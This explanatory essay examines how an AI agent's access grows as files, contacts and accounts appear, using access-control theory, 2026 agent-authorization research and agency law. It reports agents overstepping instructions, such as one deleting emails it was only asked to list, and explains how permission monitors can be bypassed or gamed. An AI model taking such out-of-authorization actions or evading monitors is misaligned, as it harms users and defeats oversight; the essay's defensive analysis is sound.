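# Does a permission given to an AI agent grow as its environment changes?

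## What a permission covers when new files, contacts and accounts appear

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine large language models with ordinary, non-AI components to call and run external tools. With these tools, an agent can carry out tasks such as opening files, sending messages, filling in forms and paying bills. The person it works for has to give it access first. People often do this once, and the agent may then use the access for months, while new files, contacts and bank accounts appear. Whether the old permission covers these additions depends partly on the software and partly on what the person agreed to.

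Suppose that on 1 March a user sets up an assistant with permission to read a client folder, write to the people in a contact list and view the accounts under a bank login. The folder holds 40 files, the list has 12 contacts and the login shows one account. Nobody changes the settings after that. By June the folder holds 65 files, and one of the new ones is a personnel letter. The list has 20 contacts, and the login shows a second account. May the assistant read the letter, write to the eight new people and look at the new account?

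A resource is anything that access can apply to, such as a file, a contact, a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. A grant is a user's recorded decision to let an agent take certain actions on certain resources. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can reach, builds each permission from the same two parts, a specification of resources and an action, so reading the client folder and editing it require separate permissions. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permission checks. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also counts the agent's instructions, its planning loop and its means of handing work to other agents as part of the harness. The model itself only produces text, so the harness, or the service at the other end, opens the file or blocks the attempt.

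*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site without giving it a password. A server that the site trusts issues the printing service a token, which is a digital credential that an application presents to use a grant. The token is a string that stands for access of a certain extent and duration. Hardt's term "authorization grant" is narrower than the user's decision and means a credential that the application exchanges for the token.

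### Why coverage can grow while the grant stays the same

Let R(t) be the set of resources that exist at time t, and treat a grant G as a test that each resource either passes or fails. What the grant covers at time t is then

C(t) = { r in R(t) such that G(r) holds }.

The user chose the permission, G, but not R(t), the set of resources that exist at time t. That set changes whenever a colleague saves a file, a client sends an attachment or the bank opens an account. So C(t), the set of resources the permission covers, can grow without any change to G.

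How much a permission grows depends on how G picks out its resources. A grant by list names each resource it covers, so G(r) holds if r is one of these 40 files. A grant by description covers whatever fits the description, so G(r) holds if r is in the client folder. On 1 March both grants cover the same 40 files, and a user who checked what the assistant could open that day would see no difference, but by June the two grants differ greatly in what they cover.

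| Resources covered | 1 March, either grant | June, grant by list | June, grant by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| Contacts | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Bank accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 53 | 87 |

The grant by description covers 87 resources, 34 of which (39%) did not exist or were not yet in the folder, list or login when the user gave permission. The grant by list covers none of those 34, and its coverage can only shrink as people delete resources.

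Rules about folders usually identify files by description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, an experimental file system in which a path inherits the policy of its nearest ancestor unless a more specific rule overrides it. Under such a rule, the personnel letter becomes readable as soon as somebody saves it in the client folder, unless the user anticipated this and already wrote a separate rule for the letter.

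This behavior is intended. Designers define permissions by description so that the permissions keep working as things change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example, in *Attribute Based Access Control*, of a hospital rule covering all nurse practitioners in cardiology. Nobody has to rewrite the rule when a new nurse joins, which NIST counts among the main benefits of the method. In that example the newcomers are people who receive access, while in the client folder they are files to be accessed, but the same reasoning applies. A user who had to approve each of the 25 new files would soon doubt that the assistant was useful.

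The wording of a grant does not always show which type it is, and one grant can be both, at different levels of detail. A list containing a single bank account also describes every transaction that will ever pass through that account. *AC4A* lets a user narrow this to the transactions of a particular month, or to the most recent ones up to some number. Permission for March stops growing when March ends. Permission for the ten most recent transactions always covers ten, but by June all ten may be different, so counting the covered resources would not reveal the change.

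A system can also let users decide separately about existing and future resources. The database system PostgreSQL, for example, has a command that sets privileges only for objects created later. The user on 1 March had no such choice, because one click covered both the 40 files on the screen and every file added later.

### Four things that "the permission grew" can mean

Most people think of new files appearing in an existing folder, but people also complain that an agent's permission "grew" in at least three other situations. A fix for one may not help with the others.

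The client folder is a case of what we can call growth by arrival, in which new resources fit an old description. The same can happen with tools. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can now do more, although nobody has released new code, so they recommend a fresh approval whenever a tool is added. The change can also start inside the agent, which may learn a skill or store a new memory. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a change by its effect on the agent's authority, regardless of where the change started.

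Growth by connection happens when a permitted resource leads to others through a link or a stored credential. Suppose one of the 40 original files contains the password to the client's invoicing portal, which holds 200 invoices. The grant still covers only the 40 files, but the assistant can also reach the invoices if its harness lets it open web pages. A grant that lists each permitted file does not prevent this, because the file with the password is on the list.

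Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give a purer example. An agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The payment and receipt are valid, the amount is within the limit and the order matches the instruction. But the machine the provider delivers comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, so the agent ends up with powers that nobody approved. Zhu and Wang conclude that permission to acquire something and permission to use what arrives should be separate decisions.

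A permission can also grow by persistence, when it outlives its purpose. Suppose the job in March was to prepare the client's annual accounts, and the assistant finished in April. If nothing ends the grant then, it is a standing grant, one that stays in force after the task for which the user gave it. In June the assistant can still open the same 40 files, although the reason for the grant has gone. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a cached credential can give access long after the user intended it to lapse.

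The purpose of a permission can also end partway through a job. Zhang and Zhang discuss a coding agent that goes from editing and testing code to pushing it to a remote branch. The model, harness and list of tools stay the same, but the push has effects outside the user's machine, and a permission that made sense for the editing may no longer be valid for the release.

A permission grows by interpretation when the agent reads its instruction more broadly than the user meant it. This can happen without any change in the grant, the resources or the date. On 2 March the user asks the assistant to draft a reminder about an unpaid invoice, and the assistant drafts and sends it. The recipient is one of the 12 contacts, so no check fails. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar story. Emily asks an agent which messages in a work inbox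 could be removed, and the agent lists them but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. They are promotions and low-priority mail, and nothing of value is lost. This is still an out-of-authorization action, meaning one outside what the user's instruction allowed, whether or not it does harm.

An auditor with full access to the settings, files and credentials could in principle establish arrival, connection and persistence with the agent switched off, because these concern what software allows. Interpretation concerns what the agent does, so the auditor can observe it only while the agent is running.

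Published categories do not always follow this division. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's boundary by four components: the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may keep going. Drift is any step over that boundary that comes from the agent's own pursuit of its goal, without an attacker. Over-privilege that existed before the agent started is treated separately. Despite its name, the paper's category of time drift is a form of interpretation rather than growth by persistence, because it refers to an agent that carries on or makes new plans past the intended end of its work, and would not include a token that nobody cancelled. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the division used here. It lists doing more than the user delegated in the current task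 as a boundary violation, and the spread of access from its first purpose into later activities as an overextension of delegated authority.

### Permission and authorization

With agents, it helps to use "permission" for what the software will allow and "authorization" for what the user agreed to. Standard usage treats the two as near synonyms, and NIST's glossary entry for *authorization* includes the definition "the right or a permission that is granted to a system entity". That causes little confusion in a system where an administrator writes exact rules and programs do fixed things. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent's ability to delete files does not amount to permission (authorization, in the terms used here) to delete them. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about credentials, since an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular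 request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) want permission systems to display the distinction.

Suppose 24 of the 25 new files are ordinary client papers that the user would want the assistant to read, and the letter is the exception. With a grant by description, the software allows all 25 and is wrong about one, while with a grant by list it blocks all 25 and is wrong about 24. The grant by description leads to far fewer mistakes, but its one mistake is harder to correct. When the assistant cannot open a client paper, it reports the problem and the user can fix it in a minute. When it reads the letter, quite possibly nobody notices, and no later change to the settings can undo the reading.

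Software permissions can carry some information about what the user wanted. Somebody who shares a folder when they could have shared single files has given some sign of wanting later files included, much as a new bookkeeper with a key to the filing cabinet would expect to open next month's papers too. The sign is weak if sharing the folder was the only option. Sharing the folder is hardly a sign of wanting to include a letter about somebody's conduct at work that ended up there by accident.

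Authorization also doesn't guarantee permission. The user can tell the assistant to read everything the client sends, but if the permission covers only a list of forty files, the assistant still can't open the forty-first.

Surapani and colleagues explain why it is hard for users to close the gap by writing better instructions. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, and the agent infers a chain of operations from it. The instruction does not list the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time limits in a form that a machine could check. Users also want different limits. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets passport details go only to recognized airlines. It would frustrate a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would be too lax for one who never wants the details shared.

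Authorization also depends on facts that the agent may not have. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, an operation's authorization depends on the request, the organization's rules and the complete state of the world, so two users can type identical requests and only one of them be entitled to the result. The agent sees only some of these facts, so at a given moment it may have enough evidence to go ahead, enough to know that it must not, or too little to decide. For example, if the personnel letter has an uninformative file name, the assistant cannot tell what it is without opening it, which is the very act that may not be authorized.

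Each kind of growth calls for different evidence. For arrival, the best sources are platform documentation and agents' code, which show whether a grant selects its resources by name or by a broad label such as an OAuth scope. For connection, the source is a branch of security theory that studies how access spreads from one object to the next. It produced the idea of a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. For persistence, the sources are expiry rules, the approvals that harnesses keep on disk, and the law, which dealt with human agents and changed circumstances long before software existed. Interpretation can be studied in controlled experiments, where researchers hold the grant and the resources constant and watch what the agent does. To learn what users had in mind, someone has to ask them, and only trials of narrower grants can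 measure how much less work agents finish within a tighter boundary. Incidents bear on all four kinds of growth but are hard to sort. Wang and colleagues examined 695 of them and found that reports rarely record approval requirements, persistence or the scope of action consistently.

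## What security theory proves about the spread of access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way a user called O'Hara could get access to file X. Checking whether O'Hara has access today does not answer the question, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people with access, or change who may edit that list, and so on.

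The same question applies to the assistant with the client folder. On 1 March it cannot open the personnel letter, which nobody has written yet. Could a series of ordinary steps by the user, a colleague or the assistant itself let it open the letter later? Since the 1970s, computer scientists have proved under what conditions such a question can be answered in advance, and they have designed systems in which access spreads only along traceable routes.

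### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formulates the question mathematically by describing a computer's permissions as an access matrix. The matrix has a row for every subject, which is an active party such as a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The assistant's row shows everything the assistant may do, and the letter's column shows who may do what with the letter.

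Only commands can change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, the command an owner uses to share a file tests for the right "own" in the owner's cell and then enters "read" in a friend's cell.

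Creating an object adds an empty column, so at first nobody has any right over the new file, though the command usually goes on to make the creator its owner. The assistant gains access through an old right only if some command connects that right to the new column. In one example from the 1976 paper, which works much like a folder, a subject with an "indirect" right over a second subject can read whatever the second one can read. If the client folder is that second subject, then when a colleague saves the letter, the save command enters "read" in the folder's row. The assistant can now read the letter even though its own row has not changed since 1 March, so an auditor who checked only that row would miss the change.

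A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Many leaks are harmless because people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest checking safety only after removing from the matrix the subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on.

Their main theorem is that no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix of every system. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each tape cell is a subject that owns the next one, so the subjects form a line. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine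 is reading. Each possible move is a command, and when the machine runs past the end of the tape it has used so far, the command creates one more subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for safety could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do in general.

This result depends on an endless supply of new subjects. If nothing new can be created, the matrix has a fixed size, and one could in principle check every possible state. That would still be slow, because one right, two subjects and 40 objects make 80 cells and 2^80 possible states, more than 10^24. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reviews which other restrictions help.

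| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No, even if each command tests at most two rights |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests at most one right | Yes |
| Each command performs one primitive operation | Yes, but probably in exponential time if the commands can vary |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |

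In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two mistakes in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof about single-operation commands, which wrongly assumed that deletions can be ignored. The other concerned how the general question relates to the question about a particular object. The main theorem still holds. Tripunitara and Li also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a particular subject can get a particular right over a particular object, which is the version of the question a user would probably ask.

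Harrison and colleagues point out that a designer may still prove a particular system safe despite the theorem. The client folder doesn't need a proof, because anyone who can save a file there can, by design, make that file readable by the assistant. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that can start subagents, install tools and pass credentials on, because new subjects can appear without limit and their rights can combine in ways that nobody wrote down beforehand.

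### Take-grant, where the answer comes quickly

According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year, 1976, for which an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size. The take-grant model draws subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Instead of allowing any commands at all, it has four rules:

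- Take: a subject with the right "take" over a second point can copy to itself any right that the second point has over a third.
- Grant: a subject with the right "grant" over a second point can give it any right that the subject has over a third. (This is narrower than a grant in the sense of a user's recorded decision.)
- Create: a subject can make a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has.

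In the client folder example, the assistant gains access to the letter in three steps. The colleague has the "grant" right over the folder, and the assistant has the "take" right over it. First, the colleague creates the letter and gets the right to read it. The colleague then grants this right to the folder, which corresponds to saving the file there. Finally, the assistant takes the right from the folder. The assistant never received a new right over the folder, and the colleague may not know that the assistant exists.

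The general test looks for paths like this one. Bishop calls a group of subjects an island if arrows labelled "take" or "grant" connect them directly, in either direction. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. Rights can also cross between islands over a bridge, which is a chain of passive objects whose arrows point in suitable directions. The folder is a bridge between the colleague and the assistant. An algorithm can determine whether the assistant can ever read an existing file. It looks for a subject that can obtain the right to read the file, then checks whether islands and bridges connect that subject to the assistant. Unlimited creation does not stop this test from working, because new points cannot connect two parts of the graph that were previously unconnected.

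The test assumes that everybody cooperates, so a "yes" means only that access could spread if the right people acted. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) refines the test in two ways. It defines theft as a transfer in which no original holder of a right grants it to anybody, although a holder may still be tricked into helping in some other way. It also calculates how many subjects have to act for a transfer to happen. For the letter, the number is two: the colleague who saves it and the assistant that takes the right to read it. If the number were ten, the user could reasonably worry less.

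Take-grant also helps explain growth by connection. The model separates the right to read from the right to take, and a program that may read a file gets only its contents. But anyone who reads the file containing the invoicing password can use the portal, so the right to read has in effect become a right to take. The graph of recorded permissions has no arrow for this, because the operating system treats the password as ordinary text. An analysis based on that graph would wrongly show the 200 invoices as out of reach.

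The four original rules are de jure, meaning that they change the recorded rights. They don't cover cases where information moves but no right does. In Bishop's example, someone shows a user a document that the user has no right to read. The model handles such cases with a second set of rules, called de facto rules, which describe how information could flow. Under one of these, an object can act as a mailbox. If one subject can write to it and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second.

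### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If the spread of access is hard to predict, granting less of it is an obvious precaution. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to check when something goes wrong. A standing grant violates the principle as soon as the job is over, even if the grant was exactly right when it was made. A grant by list can violate it from the first day, for example if the annual accounts need six files and the list contains forty.

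Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse access unless a rule allows it. In a large system, they argue, nobody will have thought properly about every object, and people notice sooner when access is wrongly refused than when it is wrongly granted. Still, people had practical reasons for sharing whole folders. Saltzer and Schroeder mention that a time-sharing system at MIT introduced shared catalogs in 1962 because they were easier to build than a list of users for each file.

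Most programs have far more access than their job requires because they run with ambient authority, which means they can use any access their account has just by naming a resource. Two Unix commands for copying a file show how access can be given more narrowly. In `cp notes.txt copy.txt`, the program receives two file names and opens the files itself, which it can do because it may open anything the user may open. In `cat < notes.txt > copy.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open connections. `cat` needs no other access to copy the file, but ordinary Unix still gives it all of the user's access.

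Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes what can go wrong when a program combines ambient authority with names supplied by someone else. Its example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, was in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they changed the compiler to write them to a file called STAT in the same directory.
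3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

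The user had no right to change BILL, and nothing in the compiler's job required changing it. Hardy says the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the license. The compiler had access from both the user who ran it and the license, and it could not specify which to use for a particular file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot check for the name SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. Checking for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and Hardy asks whether somebody would have to modify the compiler every time a new file appeared in SYSX. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of access, but some programs soon needed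 more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

There are two faults here. The first is that the license was a grant by description, which covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file. A grant by list, naming only STAT, would have stopped the permission from growing and saved the billing records. The second is that the compiler used its own access on a file that someone else chose. The list would not have fixed this, because, as Hardy notes, a user could still have typed STAT as the name of the output file and ruined the statistics.

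An assistant that reads email can make the same mistake. Suppose a client writes "please attach the letter about the March complaint", and the assistant finds the personnel letter and sends it. The client has no right to the letter, but the assistant used the access it got from the user to send a file that the client named.

### Capabilities, and what a folder does to them

Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT, and the user would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability to BILL could not pass BILL as the output file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority", meaning that nobody can refer to a resource without also having the right to use it.

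They add that capabilities suit systems in which new subjects keep appearing. An access list has to name its subjects, and keeping track of them all is tedious, so practical systems name users or large groups of programs. With capabilities, every small component can be a subject. That would suit an agent that starts a helper for a five-minute task, because the helper could have only the two files it needs instead of everything the user's account can reach.

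Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, develops the idea into the object-capability model. An object is now any component that can hold references and receive messages, and a reference is a capability to send messages to one object. A component can get a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: it has the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: it creates an object and so gets the first and only reference to it.
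- Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references when making it.
- Introduction: someone with references to both objects sends it a reference to the other one.

Under these rules, a new file starts out of the assistant's reach. When a colleague creates the letter, only the colleague has a reference to it, by parenthood. The assistant cannot have one through initial conditions or endowment, because those apply when the system starts or when the assistant is created, and the letter did not exist then. The assistant can get a reference only by introduction, which means that somebody who already has one must pass it on.

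A folder, however, does this routinely. It holds references to files and returns them on request. The colleague who saves the letter gives the folder a reference to it, and the folder returns that reference when the assistant asks for its contents. Every step obeys the rules. An assistant given 40 separate file capabilities on 1 March still has those 40 in June, while an assistant given one capability to the folder can reach all 65 files the folder then holds, much as an OAuth token for a mailbox reaches next week's mail. With capabilities, the user must still choose between a list and a description, but the choice is visible because it means passing either 40 references or one.

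### What an agent may do and what it can bring about

The four rules describe how references spread, which Miller distinguishes from how effects spread. A component's permissions are the things it may do directly to objects it can reach. Its authority includes everything it can cause, directly or through others. Suppose the assistant has no access to personnel files but may send questions to a second agent, which reads them and writes summaries. The assistant has no permission to read the files, but it has the authority to learn what is in them. Authority in this sense differs from authorization, which concerns what the user agreed to. The distinction between permission and authority resembles the one between de jure and de facto transfer in the take-grant model.

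A grant by list limits permission exactly, but how far it limits authority depends on what the listed resources do when the agent uses them. If the second agent refuses every question about staff, for example, the assistant has less authority than the connections suggest. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) puts Miller's informal definitions into a small formal language. It distinguishes current limits from eventual ones. It also distinguishes limits that follow from the connections alone from limits that also depend on how the objects behave. Someone deciding in March what an assistant may safely have in June needs the eventual limits, which are usually wider.

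Because a reference can point to an intermediary, the user can also pass on a weaker version of a right they hold, but never a stronger one. This is called attenuation. Instead of a reference to the folder, the user can give the assistant a reference to a small program that forwards requests to read and rejects requests to write. The same technique can stop access from growing as new files arrive. The program could forward requests only for a fixed list of the 40 files present on 1 March, or it could admit new files only if they come from the client's address.

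If a read-only intermediary for the folder returns ordinary references to the files, the assistant can use them to write to the files. To prevent this, the intermediary must apply the restriction to everything the assistant obtains through it. Programmers call such an intermediary a membrane. With a membrane, the assistant can still read the personnel letter when it arrives but cannot edit it.

The user can revoke access in a similar way, with a switch that makes the intermediary stop forwarding. The assistant's reference is then useless, wherever the assistant has stored it or passed it on. File references that came through a membrane also stop working, but direct references that bypassed it keep working. Saltzer and Schroeder raise another problem: an owner may withdraw access while a user is working with a file. Letting the user finish may expose something sensitive, but cutting the work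 off may cause serious disruption.

Withdrawing access becomes harder once agents pass it to each other. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export, after which the organization revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's access depended entirely on that grant, but it may go ahead if the organization had also given the agent access independently. Before the revocation, a list of who can access what would be the same in both cases. The paper proves that with N parties below the organization, a single such list can be consistent with at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories that call for different decisions later. For ten parties, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion.

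A system can tell all these histories apart with 45 bits, so storage is no obstacle, but it must record who gave access to whom. Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could work out the right decision, using pairs of tests that needed opposite answers. Given only a short extract of the events, each of four open-weight models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16. Looking up the decision in a trusted record is evidently much more reliable than asking the model to reconstruct it.

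### A fixed ceiling for an agent that changes

In all these models a subject is a row, a point or an object, and it does not matter if the subject becomes a different kind of thing. But an agent can change a great deal while using the same grant. Zhang and Zhang therefore ask both how much the agent may do and whether the grant still applies to the agent now using it.

Their answer has three parts, all settled when the user gives the permission. The ceiling B is a set of effects that the agent must never exceed, where an effect is a type of action on particular resources, such as reading a certain file. The active authority P(t) is what the agent may do at time t, and it starts somewhere inside B. The third part, the transition envelope, is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive. ("Active authority" refers to what the system will permit at that moment, so it is closer to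 Miller's permission than to Miller's authority.)

Active authority can shrink at any time. To expand it, the software needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies, perhaps a record of successful work. Whatever the software proposes, a monitor outside the agent then applies one operation:

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B.

Suppose B contains reading client files and drafting messages, and P(0) contains only reading. After a good month, the software proposes reading, drafting and sending. Intersecting that proposal with B keeps reading and drafting but removes sending, regardless of how good the month was. Only a new decision by the user can replace B.

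The theorem says that changes in the agent cannot carry its effects past the ceiling. Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor understands action a to request, and Eff(S, a) for the effects that the action really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has admitted.
2. Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), so an action never does more than the monitor understood.
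3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to a helper, lies inside a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

Now take any protected effect. By the first assumption, it came from some admitted action a. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P(t). Together with the second and third assumptions, this gives

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B.

So the effect is within the ceiling. For a helper, the third assumption supplies the last step in the same way. The fourth assumption guarantees that the monitor made these checks. The proof does not depend on how or how often the agent changed, and the result holds even if an attacker controls the model.

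The proof is short because its assumptions already contain nearly all of the result, and each of them can fail in practice. The first fails if the assistant can use the invoicing password from a program that the monitor does not watch. The third fails if a helper inherits all its parent's credentials. Zhang and Zhang instead require that a helper get only those of its parent's credentials that the subtask needs. The fourth fails if an agent with permission to edit files can edit the file that contains its own approval rules.

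The second assumption is the hardest to check. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent may read a repository, edit source files and run tests, but has no tool that uses the network. The harness then reloads its settings with a network service added and does not notify the monitor. The agent asks to run local tests as before, and the monitor correctly admits the request, but the new settings send the results to an outside server. This can happen any number of times, so the damage has no limit even though the other assumptions all hold.

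A careful monitor would consider everything the agent could achieve by combining permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang define this set too, and it corresponds roughly to what Miller calls authority. But if the permitted actions include running arbitrary commands, no algorithm can compute the set in general, for the same kind of reason as in the 1976 theorem. So the monitor has to overestimate it, and will sometimes stop an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

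Evidence of good performance needs similar care. If the agent can produce the evidence itself, for instance by passing tests that it also runs, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to raise P(t) to B, so the real guarantee is B, however small P(t) is today. Zhang and Zhang apply this to schemes in which an agent earns more autonomy in stages. Such a scheme is only as strict as the highest stage the agent can reach by its own conduct. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

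### Six kinds of change, and one that leaves every component alone

The ceiling limits effects, and the transition envelope lists the changes under which the grant remains valid. After any other change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action lies inside B. Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six classes, which can overlap.

| Class | Examples | Why the old grant may be stale |
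|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instruction, skill or stored memory | Something else now chooses the actions |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access | The agent may be able to cause new effects |
| Delegation | New subagent or remote planner | A party that the user never assessed uses the access |
| Task or phase | From drafting to sending, or from testing to release | The next action has more serious consequences |
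| Trust context | Text from a web page or email becomes a lasting instruction | An outsider may now influence the agent |
| Enforcement | Weaker sandbox, logging or approval rules | The safeguards behind the original decision have changed |

Not every change calls for a new approval. If changing a single byte of the agent's state ended the grant, almost any useful agent would soon stop working. One user may include routine model updates in the envelope of allowed changes. Another may have chosen a provider for legal reasons and want the grant to lapse if the provider changes, even though the assistant would still open the same files.

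When the coding agent moves from testing to release, what it needs changes although no component does, so checking the components is not enough. Zhang and Zhang define what a step needs as the collection of all effect sets with which at least one plan can complete it. While the agent is testing, one of these sets contains only running local tests. When it moves on to pushing the code to a remote branch, every plan must change that branch, so every set must include that change.

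Suppose the user expected a release at some point and so set a ceiling that covers the whole repository, including its remote branches. The push is then inside B, so a monitor that checks only the ceiling will allow it. If the envelope covers editing and testing but not starting a release, the push makes the grant stale and the user has to decide again, even though a fingerprint of the agent's software would show no change.

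To enforce this, the monitor must recognize that a release has begun. That may be simple for a push, which is a distinct command. It is harder to tell whether an email is still part of preparing the accounts. Zhang and Zhang leave how to build a reliable judge for such questions as an open problem, though their theorem about effects does not need one. They have not yet measured how often grants go stale in real products or how often a monitor would interrupt users unnecessarily.

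### When the ceiling is a description

The main objection to the fixed ceiling is that a description can satisfy the theorem and still come to cover more. Suppose B is "read all files in the client folder", and by June the folder contains the personnel letter. If the assistant reads the letter, the effect is inside B and the proof still holds.

Whether B has stayed fixed depends on what counts as a resource. If a resource is a location, such as any path that begins with the folder's name, B contains every path that could ever exist there. That set is the same in June as in March, although more of the paths are in use by June. If a resource is a particular file, wherever it is stored, "the files in the folder" is a different set after each save. B then changes without a new decision by the user, which the model forbids. The user could avoid this by freezing the set on 1 March, but that produces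 a grant by list.

The theorem holds when access is defined by location, but it has little bearing on the letter. Defining access by particular files gives real protection but also excludes the other 24 new files. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high ceiling makes the result weak and a low one interrupts useful work, and they offer no general method for choosing between them. Their six classes do not clearly include the arrival of an ordinary file, which adds no tool or credential and starts no new phase. If the assistant saved the letter's text as a lasting instruction, that would count as a change in trust context, but merely reading the letter would not.

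Access within the ceiling can also grow more than a count of resources suggests, because effects combine. If the assistant may read any client file and write to any contact, it had 40 × 12 = 480 ways to send one file to one person in March and has 65 × 20 = 1,300 in June. Each reading and each message is within the ceiling, so the theorem does not rule out sending the personnel letter to one of the new contacts. Zhang and Zhang state that the theorem covers only single effects and that keeping information from flowing between them takes separate controls.

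Still, their model allows a better arrangement than relying on the ceiling alone. The user could set the ceiling B broadly, as the whole folder, and have the active authority P(t) start as a list of the 40 files. A new file would then be inside B but outside P(t), and the monitor would admit it only on evidence that the assistant cannot produce, such as the user's approval or a label from a trusted filing system. Nobody would have to write a new grant for each client paper, and the assistant could not open the letter without such evidence. If the assistant could instead admit files that it judged to be ordinary client papers, it would have to look at them first, and the guarantee would again only confine it to the whole folder.

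## What the law says about authority when circumstances change

A monitor can check whether a file is on a list or in a folder, but not whether the user would want the assistant to read it. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because people give keys, passwords and signing powers to bookkeepers, brokers and relatives, and later acquire new property and secrets.

An AI system is not an agent in law, so the rules for human agents apply to it only by analogy. Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. The Restatement summarizes American court-made law, and judges often follow it, though it is not a statute. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. An AI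 assistant cannot owe duties or pay damages, but the firm that supplies it could in principle be somebody's agent, because a company counts as a person in law.

Suppose that on 1 March the user hired a human bookkeeper to prepare the annual accounts and handed over the same folder, contact list and bank login.

### What the bookkeeper may do in June

The Restatement calls the person who gives authority the principal. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives "when the agent determines how to act". Whether the bookkeeper has authority to do something in June therefore depends on what a reasonable bookkeeper would understand in June, so authority can widen or narrow without a new instruction.

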